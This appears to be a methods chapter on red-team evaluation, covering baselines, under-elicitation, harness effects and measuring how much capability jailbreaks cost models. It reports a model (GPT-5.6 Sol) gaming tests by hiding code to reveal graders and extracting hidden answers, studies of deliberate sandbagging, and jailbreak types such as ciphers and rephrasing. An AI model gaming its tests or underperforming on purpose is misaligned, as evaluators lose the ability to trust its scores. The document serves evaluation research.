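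Variants of one task don't count as separate tasks. If a tester writes ten versions of an email exercise, a model that cannot use the email program fails all ten. Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so a calculated sample size is best treated as a minimum.

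### A general suite or a matched one

General suites such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, are ready to use. They rarely provoke refusals, and testers can compare their results with published scores to catch a faulty set-up. A suite matched to the attack's domain measures the relevant ability more directly, but someone usually has to write it, it tends to be small, and in biology or cybersecurity its tasks are more likely to trigger filters. The choice depends on how well general ability predicts ability in the attack's domain.

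A method for studying this comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflected safer models or merely more capable ones. They took 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and calculated a capabilities score:

1. Put the results in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
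2. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most.
3. Multiply each model's row by these weights. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so one number captured most of the differences in their ability. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on either just by training a larger model.

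For three kinds of jailbreak, capability and resistance had a correlation of −28% to −43%, which means the more capable models tended to resist somewhat less. A weak model's failed attempts may also count as resistance, so the more capable models were not necessarily more likely to try to comply.

Hazardous knowledge correlated strongly with general ability. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, the correlations were between −81% and −88%. They are negative because more knowledge counts as less safe. A general suite is therefore a fair guide to which of two models knows more about a dangerous subject, at least among models as varied as these, which ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. It is a much weaker guide to whether a given model can complete a given task.

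The capabilities score also depends on the models and benchmarks used to compute it. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a small Qwen model scored −7.56, but these numbers are meaningful only within that set. To add a new model to an old scale, testers need the original means, variances and weights. The method is still worth reusing for current models, but the 2024 weights hardly are.

### The July 2026 audit of agent benchmarks

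General suites do less well for agents, which need more than knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models, released in 2024–25 by nine developers, on four agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to planted instructions, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for most of the analysis.

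The researchers measured general capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and GPQA Diamond. They then calculated partial correlations between the safety benchmarks and three other outcomes: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to three jailbreak templates. To do this, they ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that the capability ranking predicts, and correlated what remained.

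| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (not adjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records judged correctly | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only one of the adjusted correlations, 0.72, is clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.0005). It is also the least surprising, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests. The others may be real or noise, because each is based on only 19 to 21 models. With 18 models, such a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or larger. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 would take about 47 models, by the usual approximation.

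The researchers found that a small group of models can give misleading results. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 across their first seven models but +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation with a magnitude of at least 0.5.

These results are a reason not to "correct" a safety score for general capability and treat what remains as willingness. More capable models tended to succeed more at tasks but avoid blackmail less, so the same correction cannot suit every outcome. When the researchers extended the blackmail comparison to 40 models, the figure shrank from −0.44 to −0.16, although that change could be due to chance.

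The adjustment also corrects only for what MMLU and GPQA measure, which is knowledge, not tool use. This matters for AgentHarm, where a failed attempt at harm counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, but the second-lowest GPQA score. In InjecAgent, it followed planted instructions in most cases where its output was valid. It may simply have been bad at carrying out harmful tasks, and adjusting for its science knowledge would correct for only part of that.

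A matched suite is therefore the better basis for an estimate about an agent, with the capability score reported beside the safety score and not subtracted from it. The suite itself still needs checking. In a pilot, Wang, Han and colleagues found that a tool-use benchmark rewarded strict command formatting, so a low score might have reflected formatting errors more than a lack of ability. A short general suite is also worth running, mainly to confirm that the model performs about as well as its developer reports.

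### What to freeze and record

After the first attacked run, any change to the suite calls for a new version number and a new baseline. The record should cover:

- Task text: the exact wording, any files, and an identifier for every task. The paper and documentation for R-Judge give 569 records, but the published files that Wang, Han and colleagues used hold 571.
- Model identifier: the dated version and the company serving it, along with which safeguards were on. Providers sometimes run the same model with a shorter context or at lower numerical precision, which can make it less capable.
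- System prompt: the full text, even if it is empty.
- Harness: the version of the code, the prompt templates, the available tools and whether the model had internet access. An agent that is online may look up the answers.
- Sampling settings: temperature (which controls how random the output is), the related cut-offs known as top-p and top-k, and reasoning effort. Setting the temperature to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, and Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.
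- Token budget: the limits on each answer and on the whole task, and how to score an answer that gets cut off.
- Number of attempts: how many the model gets, and whether the score is their average, the majority answer or the best one. An attacked model with five tries will look stronger than an unattacked model with one.
- Judge and scoring rule: the judge's exact version, prompt and rubric, and the treatment of invalid output. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent tasks and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and 74% if every one counted as safe.

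Testers should also keep the complete transcripts, including the judge's. Then, if someone finds a fault in the scoring, they can rescore the old answers without running the model again. Wang, Han and colleagues published frozen logs that let others repeat their analysis without new runs. New runs may not match the original results, because outsiders cannot fully control which version of a commercial model they are using.

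### Public or private tasks

Anyone can inspect the tasks in a public suite, repeat the test or find mistakes in the answer key. But the tasks may end up in training data, and a developer under pressure to show good results can tune a model to them. Keeping the questions or the answers private reduces these risks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

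When reference tasks are private, readers must trust the testers' description of their content and difficulty. Testers can reduce the need for trust by publishing the scoring code, some sample tasks and a cryptographic hash of the full suite, and by letting an independent evaluator inspect the unpublished tasks in confidence. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so publishing it before the attack lets testers prove later that they did not swap the tasks. Private tasks also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it.

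A public suite is often good enough for comparing one model across two conditions, since the model has had the same exposure to the tasks in both. There is a stronger case for private tasks when comparing different models, because one may have trained on the questions and another may not have. Testers who have the resources for both can run a public general suite that others can check and a private matched suite for the main estimate.

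## Measuring the baseline at the model's full ability

Even with the tasks and settings frozen, testers can record a score far below what the model can do. The prompt may leave it no room to reason, the harness may lack a tool, or a token limit may cut its answers short. Testers call this under-elicitation. A baseline that is too low makes an attack seem less damaging to the model's ability than it is, and a low enough baseline makes the attack seem to improve the model's performance. The mistake is easy to make because red-teamers routinely refine their attack prompts but may see the baseline as a formality.

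### What a weak baseline would have hidden

The appendices to the jailbreak study by Zhu and colleagues show how large the error can be. The simplest of their ten prompting strategies, called Direct, asks for the answer immediately and begins the answer for the model. Without a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.1% on GPQA Diamond with Direct and 85.9% with the best of the ten strategies. Under the 28 jailbreaks, it averaged 70.9% with the best strategy for each.

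The jailbreaks therefore lowered the model's score by 15 points on average. A tester who used only Direct as the baseline would have reported a gain of almost 15 points.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this error by defining the baseline as the best score over the same ten strategies with the jailbreak left out. One of the ten, Decode First, tells the model to decode the question before answering. At maximum reasoning effort, it gave Opus 4.6 its best unattacked score on GPQA Diamond, 92.4%, even though the questions were in plain English and needed no decoding. The prompt also makes the model restate the question, which perhaps helped.

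Across all the models combined, no strategy was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, but a tester with a single model may find that one strategy stands out more. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, Decode First was best 34% of the time.

The researchers added a maximum-effort setting because Opus 4.6 scored low in the standard set-up. With the Direct prompt, maximum effort raised the GPQA score only from 56.1% to 59.1%, but maximum effort and a better prompt together raised it to 92.4%. Testers who vary one setting at a time can miss such combinations.

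Better elicitation can also raise or lower the measured loss. On GPQA, maximum effort reduced the loss from 15 points to 5. On CloningScenarios, a set of questions about DNA cloning, the loss grew from 13 points to 24, because the unattacked score rose from 75.8% to 97.0% while the attacked score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The published baseline percentages are consistent with a set of 33 questions, so the baseline rise amounts to seven more right answers and may be partly luck.

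A quick baseline understates a model's ability less on tests of recall. Averaged over the models, the best strategy beat Direct by 25 points on GPQA but by only one point on WMDP's biology questions.

### The equal-effort rule

The remedy is to put the same effort into testing the model with and without the attack. Both conditions get the same list of prompting strategies, number of attempts, tools, token budget, and rule for choosing which score counts. If a cipher works best with one strategy and the plain question with another, each condition should use its own best strategy, even though the prompts will then differ.

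Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions with a plain prompt and 80% with the best of ten prompts. A jailbreak reduces both figures by a fifth, to 48% and 64%.

| Prompting | No attack | Attacked | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt in both conditions | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Best of ten in both conditions | 80% | 64% | −16 points |
| Best of ten in the attacked condition only | 60% | 64% | +4 points |

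The last row makes a real loss of a fifth look like a small improvement. The first row follows the equal-effort rule and gives the right proportion, but only because the jailbreak in this example does equal damage to both prompts. That assumption is seldom safe in practice, as the results for Opus 4.6 at its two effort levels show. Both measurements should therefore use the same high effort level.

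Reporting the best score from ten prompts can hide a loss even if the prompts are equally good. Suppose the model's true score is 70% without the attack and 66% with it, and each run has a standard error of 3 points. The best of ten independent runs will average about 1.54 standard errors above the true score. The attacked model's best score will therefore average 66 + 4.6 = 70.6%, which hides the loss if the unattacked model is run only once and scores 70%. Giving both conditions ten runs restores the four-point difference on average, but both scores are then too high. Scoring the chosen prompts on held-out questions removes this upward bias.

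Red-teamers retry both to get past refusals and to get better answers, so the number of attempts needs particular care. Suppose a tester tries 20 variants of a jailbreak on each four-option question and counts the question as solved if any answer is right. Random guessing would then solve 99.7% of the questions. Giving the unattacked model 20 tries as well would be fair but uninformative, since both scores would be close to 100%. It is better to retry only until the model answers and to score that first answer, both with and without the jailbreak.

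Giving both conditions the same token budget can still favour one of them. The median jailbreak used by Zhu and colleagues added about 2,200 tokens to a GPQA question and almost 16,000 to a cloning question. If the budget includes the input, a long cipher leaves the model fewer tokens for its response. This is a disadvantage of the attack if real attackers face the same limit. Otherwise, testers should raise the limit for both conditions until neither reaches it.

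### How large a budget is enough

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when testers raise the limit. The team, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models budgets well above the usual ones. When a run exceeded a model's context window, the model received a summary of its earlier work in that run. Models could also submit any number of answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the enlarged one.

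| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
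| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. But both gains are as large as many of the losses that baseline checks are meant to measure. A small budget was enough for HealthBench, so testers have to find out how large a budget their own tasks need.

They can do this by plotting the score against the tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is still rising at the limit:

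growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million, the growth is 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat growth of less than one point per tenfold increase as a plateau. This standard is strict, because with 100 tasks and five runs of each, the last doubling of the budget can add only one successful run in 500.

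By this measure, all six models tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. The same six were still improving when they reached the limit on TerminalBench, as were all ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. A baseline taken from a rising curve is a lower bound, and testers should label it as one. A flat curve may not show a model's full ability either, because a timeout or a cap on steps can also flatten it.

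The benign task used for the baseline also has to give the same feedback as the attack task. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when they only confirmed that they had saved it. An agent attacking a computer system often gets this kind of feedback because it can see whether it has got in. If the matching benign task doesn't show the agent whether it has succeeded, the baseline will be too low.

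These scores are also based on the best answer a model submits at any point. When the researchers scored the first or last submission instead, results fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Any of these rules can be reasonable, as long as testers apply the same one to both conditions.

### A score belongs to a model and a harness

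The harness can affect a model's score more than the reasoning effort does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it.

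| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses are run at maximum effort. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The cost of a run also doesn't indicate how well it elicits the model's ability, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

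Suppose a red team attacks Astra inside OpenAI's own agent software, and Astra's score on harmless games falls from 98.6% to 70%. If the team takes its baseline from the Standard harness, it will report that the attack raised the score by seven points.

Journalists made a similar mistake with the real figures. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology site, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Sol would also have scored higher on a different harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations had tripled its results. This is the developer's own account, but it covers the same two features as the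 Provider Adapter.

The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its developer's own features. For a red-team baseline, testers should choose the harness based on the attack. If they attack a finished product, they should measure the baseline in that product. If they want to know what a well-equipped attacker could achieve, they should run both conditions in the strongest harness they can find.

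### The scoring rule can outweigh everything else

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

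| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The same runs therefore gave results that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test that a real task may not have.

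An attack may also change how often the model cheats. If a jailbreak tells the model to ignore all rules, and the judge counts cheating as success, the score under attack can rise without any gain in the ability the suite is meant to measure. Testers should decide how to score cheating before the first run and apply the same scoring rule to both conditions. If there is more than a little cheating, they should report the results under all three scoring rules. Repairing the loophole and rerunning both conditions is better still. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, so stating more clearly what is allowed may help.

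### Models that hold back

A model may also score below its full ability because it sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, as some helpful-only versions did. Unlike a refusal, sandbagging looks like a real attempt with honest mistakes. To sandbag, a model would have to treat tests differently from ordinary use, and some models show signs that they could. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. This does not show that Sol held back, but it is a reason to make the baseline tasks look as much like real use as the attacked tasks do. If only one set looks like a test, the model may recognize it, which could account for part of the gap in scores.

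Researchers study the problem with models that they have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure a model's true ability, then check how much of it other methods recover. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team five models, some of them locked this way, and asked it to find the locked ones. The team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it could train them.

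Recovering the ability was easier than detecting the lock. Prompting did not reliably restore performance, but training on a single correct example from the same test restored it fully in every locked model. Examples from other tests did not work. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A tester who only wants a baseline needs that proof less. But all the locked models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

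*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, supplied two kinds of locked model that others have used to test methods of recovering ability. One has an ordinary password lock, and the other is "circuit-broken", meaning that its training disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried six such methods on Mistral-based versions of both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password.

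| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
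| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

("Base" models have only had general training, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.)

Prompting did best or nearly best on the password-locked models, where ordinary fine-tuning recovered much less. On the circuit-broken instruct model, ordinary fine-tuning recovered more than prompting. The last row shows the researchers' own method. It identifies attention heads (small components of the network) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model holds back, and retrains only those heads. It was the most consistent method, but it requires access to the weights, and its inventors ran the comparison.

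In a second test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform. Five worked examples raised Qwen3 32B's score on MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised Mistral's score to 68%. It raised Qwen's to 64% on average, but results varied so much between repetitions that a single training run could have given a very poor score.

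It is unclear why fine-tuning did so badly on the password-locked Mistral models when a single example had unlocked the Llama ones. The two studies used different models, examples and training settings, and neither isolated the cause. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of method, repeat the ones that involve training, and keep the highest score that holds up on new questions.

Some signs that a score understates a model's ability take no extra work to check. Llama 3.3 70B, when instructed to underperform, scored about 6.5% on a multiple-choice science test, far below chance. If such answers are valid and not garbled, the model must be able to identify many of the correct ones in order to avoid them. A score under attack that is higher than a well-elicited baseline also deserves investigation, since the model may have been refusing or underperforming without the attack.

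### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also make a baseline too high. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and "creation" for training that extends what it can do. The algorithm alone does not show which has happened, because even plain fine-tuning on worked answers may use solutions from a stronger model.

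If the fine-tuning examples teach the model something new, the baseline includes an ability that the attacked model never had, and the attack appears to do more damage than it did. Fine-tuning can also damage a model, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with written trivia answers, so the baseline may be too high or too low. Using very few examples reduces the risk of teaching the model new abilities. Testers can also train a weaker model that is known to lack the ability on the same examples. If its score rises as much as the original model's, the examples are probably teaching the subject or the format of the test.

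A fine-tuned model no longer has the same weights as the one under attack, so testers should report its score next to the best score from prompting and use the prompted score to calculate how much the attack reduced the model's ability. If the fine-tuned score is much higher, the prompted baseline probably understates the model's ability, and testers should improve the prompts and harness before drawing any conclusion about the attack.

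## Measuring how much ability an attack costs the model

With a sound baseline, testers can measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so testers first have to avoid refusals, either by testing a model that doesn't refuse or asking questions that a model has no reason to refuse.

### Two controls from 2024

Souly and colleagues tried both approaches with 37 jailbreaks. They first applied each jailbreak to 313 harmful prompts, gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, and had their judge model score the answers. Dolphin is a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B that its developer had trained not to refuse. Because it already answers harmful prompts, a jailbreak can't raise its score by making it more willing. If its answers are worse under one jailbreak than under another, the first probably does more damage to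 its ability.

This control keeps the harmful subject matter, but it measures Dolphin's loss of ability, and a stronger model might handle a garbled prompt better. The judge also had no answer key, so a confident but false answer could score well.

For the second control, the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to 171 exam questions from MMLU and gave them to GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model. The questions are harmless and have known answers, so this control shows how a jailbreak affects the accuracy of a model that people actually attack. This holds only if the jailbreak's wording doesn't provoke refusals, which would count as wrong answers. With only 171 questions, a score near 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, which is too wide to reveal a modest loss from any one jailbreak.

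In both controls, the jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary models to answer harmful prompts tended to produce the worst results, with lower-quality answers from Dolphin and lower exam scores from GPT-4o. A red team that ranks attacks by how rarely the model refuses may therefore put some of the least useful ones at the top.

Another weakness of the exam control is that the jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Some attacks keep rewriting a prompt until the model complies. On an exam question, they could stop after the first try, before the rewriting had much effect on the model's performance.

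### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues solved this problem in April 2025 by making models refuse harmless questions. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K, and competition problems from a harder set called MATH.
2. Measure the original model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.2% of the biology questions and 93.9% of the GSM8K problems correctly.
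3. Make the model refuse the topic, either with a system prompt that forbids it or by fine-tuning the model on questions paired with refusals.
4. Attack the model that now refuses.
5. Compare the accuracy of the answers it gives with the original model's accuracy.

Three quantities describe the result:

bypass rate = questions answered ÷ questions asked

accuracy given an answer = correct answers ÷ questions answered

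jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy given an answer) ÷ baseline accuracy

Testers should check that step 3 worked. With the system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems, but the smaller 8B model refused only 69.5%. The 8B model would have answered nearly a third of the problems without any jailbreak, so its bypass rate overstates how well every attack works.

Step 3 could also damage the model, and the tax would then include that damage. To test for this, Nikolić and colleagues gave the 8B model social science and humanities questions, which it was still allowed to answer. It scored 83.6% before any change, 84.6% after fine-tuning to refuse mathematics, and 84.1% with the system prompt. In the 70B model, adding an instruction that cancelled the system prompt's ban restored full accuracy. The losses under other attacks therefore came from the attacks themselves.

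For multiple-choice questions, the paper's wording counts a bypass only when the model gives the correct option in the required format. Taken literally, this would make accuracy among bypasses 100% by definition, so the formula makes sense only if any valid option counts. The format requirement also means that if a jailbreak makes the model ramble and never state an option, the attempt is recorded as a failed bypass. The damage then lowers the bypass rate but doesn't change the tax. Testers can catch this by counting refusals and unusable answers separately.

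### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly before a tester makes it refuse them. Under a jailbreak, it answers 900 of the questions, 540 of them correctly.

bypass rate = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

accuracy given an answer = 540 ÷ 900 = 60%

jailbreak tax = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80 = 25%

correct overall = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

The tax means that the answers are a quarter less accurate than the baseline. An attacker who wants to know how often the jailbreak produces a correct answer would use the 54% figure. Counting the 100 refusals as wrong answers would give a loss of (80 − 54) ÷ 80 = 32.5%, which mixes lost ability with the model's remaining resistance to the jailbreak.

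The 25% has a margin of error of about five percentage points if the two scores are independent. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 15 points.

This calculation also assumes that the refused questions were as hard for the original model as the rest, because the baseline covers all 1,000 questions and the attacked accuracy covers only the 900 that the model answered. If the original model could answer all 100 refused questions, its accuracy on the other 900 was 77.8% and the true tax is 23%. If it could answer none of them, its accuracy was 88.9% and the tax is 32.5%. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating the baseline on only the questions that the attacked model answered.

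Estimates of the tax are much less certain when the bypass rate is low. One attack that Nikolić and colleagues tried got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Its low tax on that test was therefore measured on fewer than 200 questions, which may have been unusually easy or hard.

Guessing complicates comparisons between tests. With an 80% baseline on four-option questions, it keeps the tax from going much above 69%. On problems that require a written number, the tax can reach 100%. To put the two kinds of test on a more equal footing, testers can subtract the chance score from both accuracies:

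chance-adjusted loss = (baseline − attacked accuracy) ÷ (baseline − chance)

In the example, four-option questions would give a loss of 20 ÷ 55, or 36%.

Testers can also use these measurements to improve their estimate, based on benign twins, of how often the model was willing to attempt harmful tasks. Suppose an attack achieves 30% of its harmful goals, and the model completes 80% of the twins without the attack but only 60% with the same jailbreak applied. Dividing 30% by 80% gives an estimate that the model attempted 37.5% of the harmful tasks. Dividing by 60% gives 50%, which is the better estimate because it accounts for the ability the model loses under the jailbreak.

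### EvilMath and UnicornMath

A model told to refuse school mathematics may not behave like one trained to refuse dangerous requests. To test trained refusals, Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o make GSM8K problems look harmful by rewriting them around subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, while keeping the logic, numbers and known numerical answers the same. If the target model still answered, GPT-4o tried another subject, up to five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting set, called EvilMath.

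But rewriting can introduce errors into a problem, or make it so odd that the model fails to solve it. The researchers therefore made a second set, UnicornMath, with problems about unusual but harmless things such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model solved its UnicornMath counterpart, and they used UnicornMath as the baseline.

Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones. If testers had skipped this control and compared jailbroken EvilMath answers with the original GSM8K score, they would have wrongly blamed the jailbreak for that 43-point drop.

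The model will have solved some of the retained problems by luck, as with tasks chosen from a pilot run, so testers should rerun the UnicornMath versions to get a fair baseline.

Measured against the UnicornMath baseline, the attacks reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by up to 26%, even though some of them got it to answer more than 99% of the problems. In one example from the study, the model had to work out how much more cargo one smuggler earned than another. It correctly answered 20 kilograms on the harmless version. Under a jailbreak, it gave a full explanation of the smuggling version but assigned some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7 kilograms. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a complete success.

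### Losses by type of attack

The type of attack made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 70B, Nikolić and colleagues found:

- Cancelling the refusal instruction cost nothing.
- Fine-tuning the model to answer again, or filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers, cost little.
- Translating the question into another language cost more than 40% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems.
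- Having another model rephrase the request cost the most, up to 92% in mathematics.

The rephrasing result may reflect changes to the questions as much as any loss of ability in the model. The researchers told the rephrasing model to leave the core of each question alone, but a mathematics problem can become unsolvable if a single number goes missing. The attacked model then fails because the question has changed, not because it has lost ability. Testers can check for this by giving the rephrased question to a model that doesn't refuse, or by having a person read a sample.

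An attack's bypass rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost. Two attacks could get answers equally often but differ greatly in how many of those answers were right. The difficulty of the problems had no clear effect on the loss either. Some of the largest losses were on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics tests.

Most attacks reduced accuracy about as much on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B and 70B versions. On the biology questions, the attacks that most often got an answer from the 405B model also tended to reduce its accuracy the most. If this result held for all models, developers could expect jailbreaks to keep making answers less accurate as their models improved.

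### Newer models lose less

The May 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues suggests otherwise. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology and science benchmarks, and added a run of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 disguise the text with a cipher. Because the questions are harmless, the design is a larger version of the exam control that Souly and colleagues used, with the same prompting effort in both conditions.

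The study's measure of loss resembles the jailbreak tax:

relative loss = 1 − (attacked accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy)

Unlike the jailbreak tax, this measure calculates attacked accuracy over every question, so a refusal or an unusable answer counts as wrong. In the worked example, it would give 32.5%, while the jailbreak tax is 25%.

The table shows each model's relative loss, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the accuracies Zhu and colleagues published. The benchmarks run from left to right in order of how much the models gained from reasoning before answering.

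| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT (text only) | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 8% |

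(ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test.)

Much of the 7.7% that Opus 4.6 still loses at maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios, which probably has 33 questions. Without that benchmark, the loss would be about 3.5%.

Part of the improvement comes from better decoding of ciphers. In GPQA transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding the question correlated strongly with success at answering it (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of a weak model's loss may therefore come from not understanding the question. Attacks without a cipher also reduced Haiku's performance more than that of the other models, but from Sonnet 4 onwards, attacks using role-play or planted instructions mostly caused losses below 10%.

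### Recall and reasoning

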